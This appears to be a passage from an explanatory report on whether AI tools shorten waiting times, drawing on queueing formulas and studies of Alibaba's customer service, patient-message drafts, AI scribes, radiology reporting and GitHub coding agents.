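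Another laboratory experiment, *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), is closer to the AI case. Participants could follow an algorithm's advice or overrule it, and a heavier load made them more willing to follow it. This led to better recommendations than people made with no algorithm when the algorithm was the better of the two tested, and slightly poorer ones when it was the worse. The experiment supports the direction of Bartolucci and Vivo's result, but estimating the size of the effect among claims handlers or engineers requires field data, such as the measurements of review load in software teams.

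### Rescuing an overloaded team

The examples so far assumed a team that could keep up without AI, but some teams cannot. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each takes one hour, a single worker falls further behind every day, and the formula for the average wait no longer applies.

AI can stabilise such a queue if two conditions hold. Review plus expected rework must take less human time than the manual task, and enough of the tasks must go through AI. The smallest sufficient share is

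x = (λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

where τ_H (tau) is the average manual time and τ_A the average time with AI. With 1.1 tasks per hour and the same task times as before, the share is about 61%. If 1.2 tasks arrive per hour, no share is enough, because even with AI on every task the work comes to 1.02 hours per hour.

A queue that has stopped growing can still have long waits. In the case with 1.1 arrivals, the waiting-time formula gives an average wait of about 52 working hours when AI is used on 70% of the tasks, and about 14 when it is used on all of them. A manager who stopped at 70% because the backlog was no longer growing would leave customers waiting more than a working week on average.

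The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. If review takes half an hour and each repair takes 2 hours 20 minutes, AI uses less time than manual work only while fewer than about 21% of tasks come back for repair. At 22%, the team loses time overall, even if the AI drafts every letter in two seconds.

A team can also appear to meet the condition by leaving out some of the rework. If another department, an auditor or the customer deals with the errors, the AI route looks quicker than it is to the team that measures it. The VA's average claim time stops at the first decision, so it leaves out any rework after that.

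### How uneven is work without AI?

Much depends on the manual c² of 0.10, which records from a real queue suggest can be far too low. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) analysed a year of calls to an Israeli bank in 1999, including 450,000 from customers who wanted to speak to an agent. In November and December the average call took 201 seconds with a standard deviation of 248, which makes c² about 1.5. The agents had no AI, and their call times varied more relative to the average than the times for Bartolucci and Vivo's AI-assisted work. *Diffusion approximation for efficiency-driven queues* (2015) reports monthly c² values from 1.54 to 5.83 at an Israeli call centre.

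If manual tasks had a c² above about 0.63 and nothing else changed, we calculate that AI would shorten the wait at every level of load. This result is somewhat favourable to AI, because calls that vary this much by hand would also vary with AI. A fairer test is the variance budget, which is how high c² with AI can rise before the wait gets longer. For a team like the bank's, with the same 15% saving and at half load, that limit is about 3. AI could still speed up tasks while lengthening the wait, but the rework would have to be considerably worse.

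*Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (Silva, Davila and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the low figure too. In the study, 49 developers at the Brazilian company Zup Innovation built the same two app screens by hand, with a library of ready-made components, or with the company's own AI tool, which had information about the library. In the two groups without AI, c² works out at between 0.07 and 0.15 depending on the platform, compared with between 0.03 and 0.07 in the AI group. The AI group's average time was 16 to 24% below that of the group with only the library.

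In this experiment, AI made times shorter and more even, the opposite of the wedge, but its design could not have revealed one. Specialists checked each section immediately and sent faulty ones back while timing continued, so the times include early corrections. They exclude anything that broke weeks later, which is the source of the long repairs in the model. Everyone also did the same job, whereas a bank's callers want anything from a balance to a stock trade. The 0.10 probably describes the differences between people better than the differences between tasks.

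### Teams, bursts and the order of the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo treat a team as a single worker with more hours. In a team of four, a long repair ties up one person while the other three carry on, so it blocks the queue much less. Brown and colleagues give a standard approximation for several workers who share one queue. Uneven task times still multiply the wait by (1 + c²)/2, but the congestion term shrinks as the team grows. We applied this approximation to the same task times. With two reviewers, AI starts to shorten the wait at about 69% utilisation instead of 76%, and with three at about 58%. With four or more, it shortens the wait at every load.

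The approximation is rough, and Brown and colleagues advise care when using it for large call centres. Still, the wedge looks like a problem for small bottlenecks, such as the one senior engineer allowed to approve a change or the two doctors who sign the letters. Bartolucci and Vivo have this kind of bottleneck in mind, since they define capacity as the attention of the scarce reviewers rather than of the whole staff. They also suggest splitting the model into junior and senior stages, because AI could relieve the juniors and overload the people who check the work.

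The order of work also matters. The model counts a repair as part of the original task, as if the reviewer did it on the spot while the tasks behind it waited. Queueing theorists call a long job that holds up many short ones a convoy, and *The Convoy Effect* (2026) compares it to a slow truck on a one-lane road. Serving short jobs first reduces this delay.

A repair that surfaces weeks later is a separate job, and an office can decide when to do it. If repairs return at random times and join the back of the queue, we calculate that a new draft at half load waits about 0.55 hours, the same as in the manual system, instead of 0.71. If new drafts go ahead of repairs, their wait falls to 0.43 hours and a repair waits 0.74. Sensible scheduling therefore removes most of the wedge, but people who have already had one wrong answer wait longest for the right one.

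The assumption that arrivals are random is fairly realistic. Within six-minute blocks, calls to the Israeli bank arrived much as the formula requires, although the rate changed a great deal over the day. For work that comes in bursts, such as around deadlines or product releases, John Kingman's approximation replaces the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, which is 1 for random arrivals and higher for bursts.

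Under Kingman's formula, bursts of arrivals shrink the variance wedge, although Bartolucci and Vivo, who use the formula, expect bursts to make it worse. Bursts lengthen every wait, but they add the same amount to the formula's middle factor with or without AI. The extra unevenness from rework therefore matters less in proportion, and AI's lower utilisation matters more. The wedge closes when the arrival figure is 2 instead of 1, as the wait at half load is then 1.05 hours by hand and 1.02 with AI.

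Queues also shorten when people leave them. About a fifth of the bank's callers who asked for an agent hung up before reaching one. Brown and colleagues compared hourly waits with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula and found a poor fit. They attribute this to the hang-ups, which shorten long queues and which the formula does not account for. AI could instead lengthen queues if it makes requests easier to send and so raises the arrival rate λ.

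### Error rates that change

The fixed error rate is probably the assumption that matters most, because the models keep changing and the other numbers change more slowly. If review still takes half an hour and repair time stays the same, we calculate that AI shortens the wait at every load when fewer than about 9% of tasks come back, and lengthens it at every load when more than about 21% do. Between those rates, the effect depends on how busy the team is, and Bartolucci and Vivo's 15% is in the middle of that range. A better model could bring the same team's rate below 9% within a year, without any change in how the team works.

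Better checking might also help. The model assumes that a repair takes the same time however long the review was. If reviewers catch the worst mistakes first, the errors left after a careful review are quicker to fix, and the long repairs that cause the trouble become rarer. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge this and say it would weaken the wedge without removing it. But rework can arise even when the draft has no obvious mistake. *Generative AI in Action* found that AI in Alibaba's customer service could improve conversations without resolving problems more often, and customers may come back with unresolved problems.

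The model also assumes that people do all the repairs, but AI agents can now run tests and try again by themselves. Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, model a system in which an agent whose work fails a check can attempt a repair. The agent asks a human expert only to work out what went wrong, and does the rest itself.

In this model, adding an expert can reduce the total hours that experts spend. With only one expert, the agent may do best to ask for a diagnosis while the expert is free, because the expert may be busy later. With two, the agent can try a repair first and ask only if it fails, which saves expert time because many repairs succeed. Past requests for help are a poor guide to how many experts a company needs, because they depend on how hard it was to reach an expert.

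Zhou and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that combined an artificial queue with repair results for 177 real software defects. Selectively requesting diagnosis, rather than leaving all recovery to the agent, raised the share of jobs finished on time by 3.3 percentage points. Net value rose by 1.85%, but this gain was uncertain across the software projects. Both gains are modest, and because the queue was simulated, this result too is closer to theory than to field evidence.

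To judge whether AI will shorten or lengthen its queue, an organisation needs to know its manual utilisation, the average human time per task with AI, and the spread of that time, with later repairs linked to the tasks that caused them. Bartolucci and Vivo consider the spread the hardest to estimate, because it depends on rare cases that may take months to appear. Time stamps can also mislead. In the first ten months of 1999, 7% of calls at the Israeli bank lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, which Brown and colleagues say is often a response to schemes that reward short average calls. Calls averaged 185 seconds in those months and about 200 after the manager stopped the practice, so average call time had made the agents look more productive while they were hanging up on customers.

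## Customer service and clinics: do people wait less?

Chat centres, clinic inboxes and X-ray departments are good places to check queueing theory against practice, because requests arrive all day and computer systems record when each one came in and when someone dealt with it. These records could show both how long workers took and how long customers or patients waited, but researchers have mostly used them to measure how long workers took.

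### Alibaba's experiment

Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, received about 400,000 after-sales chat requests a day in early 2024, mostly about refunds and shipping fees. A chatbot handles each request first and passes the customer to a human agent if it can't solve the problem. *Generative AI in Action* reports what happened when Alibaba gave some of those agents an AI assistant.

The experiment involved 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job and most with four or five months. Alibaba chose 2,895 of them at random and gave them the assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024, while the other 3,045 worked as before. The data cover 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the assistant was introduced. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do next. Agents could send a suggestion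 with one click, edit it or ignore it.

| Outcome | Typical value | Effect of having access | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 0.04 higher | 0.18 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 points lower | 5.4 points lower |
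| Same customer back with the same issue within three days | 38% | no change | no change |

Access to the assistant saved about three seconds at the start of a chat and about five seconds over a chat of nearly eight minutes.

The "access" column gives the *intention-to-treat* effect, which compares everyone who received the tool with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. This is the relevant estimate for a manager deciding whether to switch the tool on. About 18% of the agents with access never used a suggestion, and on an average day an agent used one in 29% of chats.

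The "use" column is harder to estimate, because agents chose when to take a suggestion. They did so more often when a customer was making first contact and less often when they had many chats open, so comparing chats with and without suggestions would mix up the tool's effect with the kind of chat. The researchers relied on the random assignment instead. Access raised the share of chats with a suggestion by about 25 percentage points and shortened chats by 1.1%. If the tool works only through being used, then

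effect of use = effect of access ÷ rise in use = 1.1% ÷ 0.25 ≈ 4%

This figure is the estimated effect of going from never using suggestions to using them in every chat, for agents who used the tool because Alibaba gave it to them. The calculation assumes that having the tool on screen did not change how people worked when they ignored it. The researchers found no significant effect among agents who never used it, which supports this assumption. The figure is still an extrapolation, since few agents used suggestions in every chat.

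The 7.9% gain at the start shrank to 1.1% overall because identifying the issue takes up less than a tenth of the chat. Much of the rest is spent waiting while the customer types, looks for a photo or does something else. Over a whole chat, customers took an average of 261 seconds in total to reply, and agents took 171. The assistant made agents reply faster but had no significant effect on customers' speed. Some chats also pause while the agent contacts a seller or gets a solution approved.

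The result for repeat contacts is unusually precise, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so access to the tool probably didn't change the 38% by more than about 0.4 points in either direction. The researchers point out that Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer stayed the same. An agent who recognises a refund problem sooner still can't approve a refund that the rules forbid.

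### Why the best-rated agents got worse

The researchers also divided agents into fifths by the ratings they had received before the experiment. In the bottom fifth, access to the assistant shortened chats by 5.7% and raised ratings by 0.81 points. In the top fifth, chats didn't get shorter, ratings fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back with the same issue.

The researchers attribute this to agents dividing their attention among chats. Taobao's agents typically had between two and three chats open when starting a new one, and while an agent answers one customer, the others wait. The researchers measured this wait by how long an agent stayed away from a chat after moving to another.

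Among the top fifth of agents, using the assistant increased this time away by about 27%. Their replies slowed by 9% overall and by 19% in the closing stage, when the customer is confirming that the problem is settled. More customers came back within ten minutes, while later contacts hardly changed, as one would expect if people felt abandoned mid-conversation. Half of the switches were to another chat in its opening stage, where the assistant helps most, so these agents may have started other conversations while earlier customers waited.

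The researchers tested some alternatives to the attention explanation. Top agents didn't have more chats open than comparable agents without the tool, and their customers' problems were similar to those of other agents' customers. They used suggestions less than the bottom fifth did (18% of chats compared with 39%) and were no slower to decide on them. The evidence for the attention explanation is only suggestive, though, and the 27% increase in time away is only weakly significant.

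Part of the pattern across the fifths may also be regression to the mean. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so four weeks of ratings are a noisy measure of skill. Some agents in the bottom fifth had been unlucky, and their ratings would have risen the next month anyway, just as the ratings of some lucky agents at the top would have fallen. Comparing each fifth with control agents from the same fifth would remove this effect. But the published regressions include no separate before-and-after change for the control agents in each fifth, and the estimated gain at the bottom (0.81 points) is almost the same as those agents' raw improvement (from 2.18 to 2.98). The average effects in the table don't have this problem, because they compare the two groups as a whole.

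### The wait before the chat

The researchers did not report how long customers waited for a chat to begin. Comparing the two groups of agents would have been a poor way to measure this, because a faster agent also shortens the wait for customers served by other agents.

The previous section's formula gives a rough idea of how waits might change if every agent had the tool. In a queue with a single worker, cutting task time by 1.1% shortens the average wait by about 6% if the worker is busy 80% of the time, and by about 19% at 95%, so even five seconds could matter on a very busy day. But Taobao has thousands of agents, and a pool that large has short waits unless it is close to overload. How much working time the tool saved is also unclear, since agents spent as long typing as before.

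Repeat contacts affect the queue more than chat length does. If every contact has a 38% chance of leading to another, each problem generates about 1.6 contacts on average. Lowering that chance to 30% would reduce the number of contacts by about 11%, which would relieve the queue far more than making chats 1.1% shorter. It would also help customers, because their lead time runs until the problem is solved, not until the chat ends.

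Companies' own claims that AI has reduced calls are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer phone calls, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting it had not properly assessed whether it needed the roles.

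Both sides had an interest in the dispute, and neither gave a measurement of how long callers waited. But the bank's figure was a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. At 200 seconds a call, roughly the average at the Israeli bank in the previous section, 2,000 calls take 111 hours, or about a week's work for three people. Even at ten minutes a call, including the notes afterwards, they would occupy eight or nine people. If the union was right about overtime, the reduced team was already working close to full capacity, where small increases in work cause long waits.

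The VA did publish its waits for benefit claims, but without a comparison group that could isolate AI's effect.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal. Nurses, assistants and doctors share the inbox, and answering the messages has become a large part of clinic work. Since 2023, some hospitals have used language models to draft replies that clinicians can edit or discard.

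The first studies, published in 2024, found no time savings. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* covered 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply and wrote longer replies. In Stanford's five-week pilot, described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used drafts for 20% of replies and saved no time, but reported less mental load and emotional exhaustion.

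Later results with larger samples are only slightly better. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a New York University study of more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. When clinicians saw an AI draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. These replies took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so they may have picked the easier messages. Even if the tool accounted for the whole 24-second difference, the average saving would be about five seconds per message, and clinicians also spent time looking at drafts they didn't use.

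*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* breaks down the time spent on each message at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The figures are median seconds per message, so the parts don't add up exactly to the total.

| How the reply began | Reading before acting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| AI draft, at least 10% match with the final text | 53 | 74 | 153 |
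| AI draft, less than 10% match | 54 | 100 | 171 |

A useful draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading, because the clinician had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. The differences in total time were not statistically significant.

Support staff may save more time than clinicians. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) summarises one longer pilot in which AI drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians three seconds. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports low use in real clinics and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

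Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. The researchers predicted this from how much AI drafts differed from real replies, using a tool they had built. They left the measurement of actual editing time to future work (Patient Care Online, 2026). The Groningen timings suggest that, for the drafts clinicians choose to use, reading and editing take about as long as writing from scratch.

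All of these are measurements of clinicians' time, and patients' waits are much longer. *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024) examined 158 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. The care team took 22.4 hours on average to reply, with a median of 11.7 hours. The researchers estimated that a clinician would need 1.2 minutes to read a message and a draft from their model, RadOnc-GPT, and that the drafts could save nurses 5,200 minutes a day on 1,000 messages. The estimated saving is 5.2 minutes per message, about 0.4% of the average wait.

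Whether patients would get answers sooner depends, as in the claims office, on what the messages are waiting for. At Mayo, they usually went first to a nurse, then to a nurse practitioner or similar staff member, and then to a doctor. If messages pile up because nurses are overloaded, the estimated saving of 5,200 minutes a day, equal to nearly 11 eight-hour nursing shifts, could clear the backlog. If they are waiting for a doctor who reads messages only after the last appointment, the patient gets an answer at most five minutes sooner. The estimate also assumes that reviewing a draft takes no longer than reading it, which the Groningen results don't support.

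Researchers could measure the wait directly. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (2025) defines it as the time from a patient's first message to the first response from anyone on the care team, and also counts how many messages got a response within one and three business days. The longest 1% of waits were capped at 17,065 minutes, or almost 12 days. Hospital systems already store both times, so a trial of AI drafts could report the patient's wait without collecting new data.

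Drafts might shorten waits in a way that doesn't show up in measurements of writing time. If clinicians find editing a draft less tiring than starting from nothing, as Stanford's results suggest, they may stop putting off difficult messages until the next day. A reply that takes as long to write but is written on Monday instead of Tuesday reaches the patient a day sooner. This is speculation, but it is a better reason to expect shorter waits than the few seconds saved per reply.

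### Scribes that write the visit notes

An AI scribe listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The evidence is better here because several hospitals have run randomised trials.

The largest trial that Wang and Wang describe used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which groups of clinicians received the scribe at different times, in random order, until everyone had it. The scribe wrote 38% of the 71,487 notes. Time spent on notes fell by 0.36 hours, about 22 minutes, for every eight hours of patient time, and clinicians' exhaustion fell modestly. In a small randomised study, paediatricians felt better, but their time spent on notes, work after hours and the amount of care they billed for didn't change significantly.

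Another randomised trial compared two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla, with usual practice. Both improved clinicians' well-being, and DAX also lowered their perceived workload, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (2026). These benefits won't help patients get appointments sooner unless the clinic can also see more people.

Rotenstein and colleagues' *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 started using AI scribes. Relative to changes among the other clinicians, scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw 0.49 more patients a week. The clinicians chose whether to adopt the tool, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it measures throughput, which most scribe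 studies don't.

Suppose a clinician sees 50 patients a week, gets 50 new requests a week and has 200 people on the waiting list. By Little's law, a patient waits 28 days. With 0.49 extra visits a week, the list shrinks by about 25 people in a year, and the wait falls to about 24 days. If new requests also rise by just half a patient a week, the wait doesn't fall.

The extra visits used only part of the time saved. Saving 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours adds up to 67 minutes over a 40-hour week, while an extra half-visit takes about 15 minutes if a visit lasts half an hour. Many clinicians finish their notes in the evening, when there are no patients to see, and clinics often fix the number of appointments weeks ahead. So the time that scribes save may often come when the clinic can't use it for another appointment.

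Estimated savings also shrink when studies include a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (2025) reports that time spent on each note fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.8 among 3,442 doctors who used a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 among doctors in the same organisation who didn't. The scribe users therefore saved 12 seconds more per note than the other doctors, compared with the 30 seconds suggested by their own figures alone.

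AI scribes may not shorten visits. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026) used simulated primary-care appointments. Documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, but encounters were only slightly shorter on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Patients may get more of the doctor's attention, which is valuable, but the next patient isn't seen any sooner.

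Emergency departments seem a better place to look for shorter waits, because doctors there write many notes while other patients are waiting. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) analysed 10,336 visits and found that using the scribe was associated with 72.6 seconds less documentation per visit, after adjusting for differences between patients. That is about 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients if the doctor uses the scribe for all of them. Doctors could spend that time on the next patient, but it won't shorten the wait for patients who are waiting for a bed or a blood test. The study compared visits where doctors used the scribe with visits where they didn't, so differences that the adjustment missed could account for part of the saving.

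Clinicians also have to catch the scribe's mistakes. In a pilot that Wang and Wang summarise, reviewers checked 356 AI-written notes and found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. If a clinician skims a note and misses such an error, the time per note won't include any later rework.

### X-ray reports

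When a doctor orders an X-ray, a radiologist reads the images and writes a report. AI can draft the report or decide which images the radiologist should read first. These two uses affect the patient's wait very differently.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied the first use of a generative model that drafts X-ray reports within seconds at Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals. Radiologists who used the drafts took 160 seconds per X-ray on average, compared with 189 seconds before, a saving of 15.5%. Radiologists without the model showed no change over the same period. Colleagues who graded a sample of the reports without knowing which were AI-assisted found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of 11,980 AI-assisted reports and 16 of 11,980 earlier ones, so the time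 saved was not visibly lost to rework.

The study was not randomised, and a saving of 29 seconds per report is weak evidence that reports reach patients' doctors sooner. Huang and colleagues estimate that the saving would let radiologists cover the work in about 67 shifts instead of 79. Patients would get their reports sooner only if the department had a backlog and used those 12 shifts to clear it.

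In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists at a hospital in Singapore report on 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported on the same X-rays with software that put urgent cases first and filled in a report template with its findings. The software recognises a fixed list of abnormalities, so it is closer to older medical AI than to a language model. The median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 0.53, and mean turnaround fell by 90.6%, from 876 minutes to 82.

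Sridharan and colleagues measured those 876 and 82 minutes from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, not from when the hospital took the X-ray, and they warn against reading the figures as patients' waiting times.

Even as a measure of the radiologists' queue, the drop is suspiciously large. If radiologists read X-rays without a break in both sessions, average turnaround should fall by the same proportion as average reporting time, which fell by 77%. That would have cut turnaround to about 200 minutes, but it fell to 82. Putting urgent cases first can't explain the gap, because those took longest to report and would have delayed the cases behind them. The most likely explanation is that the first session took place during normal hospital work, with its interruptions, while the second used a saved set of images. Sridharan and colleagues also credit the software with removing administrative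 delays, but they introduced sorting and drafting together, so they can't separate their effects.

The software did change the order of the queue, however. Critical cases waited about as long as normal ones without it, but with it the median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical cases and 64 minutes for normal ones. Only 28 of the X-rays were critical, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, with a sorted list the sickest patients get their reports first, even if the total work stays the same.

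However, Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department, where AI help with chest X-rays made no significant difference to efficiency, and a study in which an AI tool for prostate scans lengthened the process. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet shown that language models speed up ultrasound reports.

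Review by a second reader can also limit how much AI drafts reduce waiting. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), junior radiologists who started from AI drafts wrote better reports, scoring 4.36 for quality compared with 4.12 for those who didn't. But a senior radiologist had to review and finalise every report before the hospital issued it. If that review is the bottleneck, better drafts will shorten patients' waits only if they make it faster.

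Flagging urgent X-rays can save far more time than drafting reports. Huang and colleagues also used their model's draft reports to look for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that may need immediate treatment. The model flagged an X-ray a median of 24 seconds after the hospital took it, while radiologists alerted the patient's team after a median of 24.5 minutes. This potential saving is almost 50 times the 29 seconds that a draft saves.

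The gain remains potential because Huang and colleagues ran the alerts without showing them to staff. Over eleven weeks and 97,651 X-rays, the system raised 78 alerts, of which 56 were real cases. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met its criteria and had prompted a radiologist to call the patient's team. In one case, an emergency department sent a patient home after the first reading missed a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later.

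## Why gains shrink between writing code and releasing software

A change to a computer program passes through more stages than an X-ray report, which usually goes from one radiologist to the patient's doctor. Someone decides what to build, writes the code, combines it with other people's work, has a colleague check it, tests it and packages it into a version that users can install. Early AI coding tools sped up only the writing of the code.

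### How much one faster stage can save

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the total working time on a new feature. An AI tool that doubles coding speed would cut total working time by 15% and raise output per hour by about 18%. A tool that wrote the code instantly would save the whole 30% and raise output per hour by 43%, which is the most any coding tool can achieve while the other stages take as long as before.

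Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Engineers now write it as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster stage used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. In the example, p is 0.3 and s is 2.

The arithmetic assumes that people can spend the saved time on the other stages. Suppose a team of ten has three people writing code and seven doing everything else, all working at full capacity. If coding speed doubles and everyone stays in the same job, the seven finish no more than before, so the team's output doesn't change. If one coder moves to the other stages, the remaining two still write a third more code than the three did, and the eight others do a seventh more work than the seven did, so output rises by 14%.

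### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain reaches each later stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store projects and work on them together. They combined public activity records with confidential data from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, on who used GitHub's AI tools.

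Developers on GitHub save related changes together as a *commit* with a short description. They put one or more commits into a pull request. Each project has its own repository, and its owners occasionally publish a *release*, a numbered version of the software.

The study covers three generations of tools. The first was autocomplete, with GitHub Copilot in 2022. Next came interactive agents such as Claude Code, which work while the developer watches. Last came autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running on a remote computer, which work alone and return a pull request.

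Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer observed exactly one year earlier who never adopted any of the tools. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same period would be risky, because many of the non-adopters may have used AI without leaving a public trace. People often try a new tool when they are busy, so the paired developer also had to be busy, which for most of the tools meant opening a pull request on the same date a year before. Among the candidates, the researchers picked the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

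They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare how far each person's weekly activity moved from that person's own earlier average with the same change in a group from another year. The table shows the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
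| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with the first generation of tools, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. These totals combine results from different people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The study didn't follow anyone from no AI to all three tools. It also has no separate release figure for autonomous agents, because the researchers couldn't tell which releases the agents' commits had contributed to.

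With interactive agents, commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%, about a fifth as much. Wordier AI code inflates line counts. Smaller commits could also inflate the commit count, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

The percentages are averages across people, so someone who rarely writes code counts as much as someone who writes it all day. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 50 to 55, the average rise is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 12%. Demirer and colleagues also calculated the gains from counts, with developers grouped by their earlier activity. Among the 10% of developers who had made the most commits, interactive agents raised commits by only 12%. Among the 10% who had released most often, releases didn't rise at all. A company whose output depends on a few very productive people should therefore expect smaller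 gains than the headline figures.

### Checks with tools that have no AI

People may be more likely to adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To see how large this bias could be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so it behaves the same on any computer.

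Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then mostly fell back within about five weeks. The lasting increase was 14% for GitHub Pro, which is within the margin of error, and 23% for Docker. Docker probably does help developers, so the researchers treat its 23% as an upper bound on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents leaves 86%.

The same check is much less reassuring for releases. Docker users released 12% more often, while users of interactive agents released 20% more often and autocomplete users 10%. Subtracting Docker's figure leaves 8% for interactive agents and nothing for autocomplete. This probably understates AI's effect, because Docker is a packaging tool and may itself make releasing easier. But the evidence that AI raises releases is still much weaker than the evidence for commits, and the true pass-through could be below a tenth.

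The change in releases also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters and by 38% among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, but by only about 1% among users of GitHub's interactive agent. They didn't rise at all among Codex users, even though those users opened 62% more pull requests of their own. The study can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of the kind of people who chose it.

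Demirer and colleagues also say their 36% for autocomplete is consistent with the 26% from the randomised Copilot experiments. But those experiments mainly counted pull requests, and the GitHub figure for pull requests is only 11%. That is within the experiments' wide margin of error, so the results don't conflict, but they agree less closely than 36% and 26% suggest.

### How much each later stage passes on

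Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines what comes from the layer below with effort at that layer, such as checking or testing. If the layer below delivers A times as much and the effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ (theta) is the weight of what comes from below. For a small increase, 1% more of it gives θ% more output. σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory, where extra wheels are useless without more frames. Below 1, extra input from one side helps less and less, and its total effect has a ceiling. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

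The researchers estimated θ and σ from autocomplete, because it affects only the writing of code. Given the 228% rise in lines of code, the values that best reproduced the smaller rises at the five later layers were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

To see what an elasticity of 0.25 means, suppose both inputs have equal weight, so θ is 0.5. These weights are ours for illustration, though the paper's appendix also uses them to calculate a ceiling. Let the layer below deliver 2.8 times as much, which is the rise in commits with all three tools:

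G = (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Final output rises by 24%. With unlimited input from below, the first term disappears and output rises by 26%. Doubling the input is enough for a 21% rise, so most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and a far better tool adds little more.

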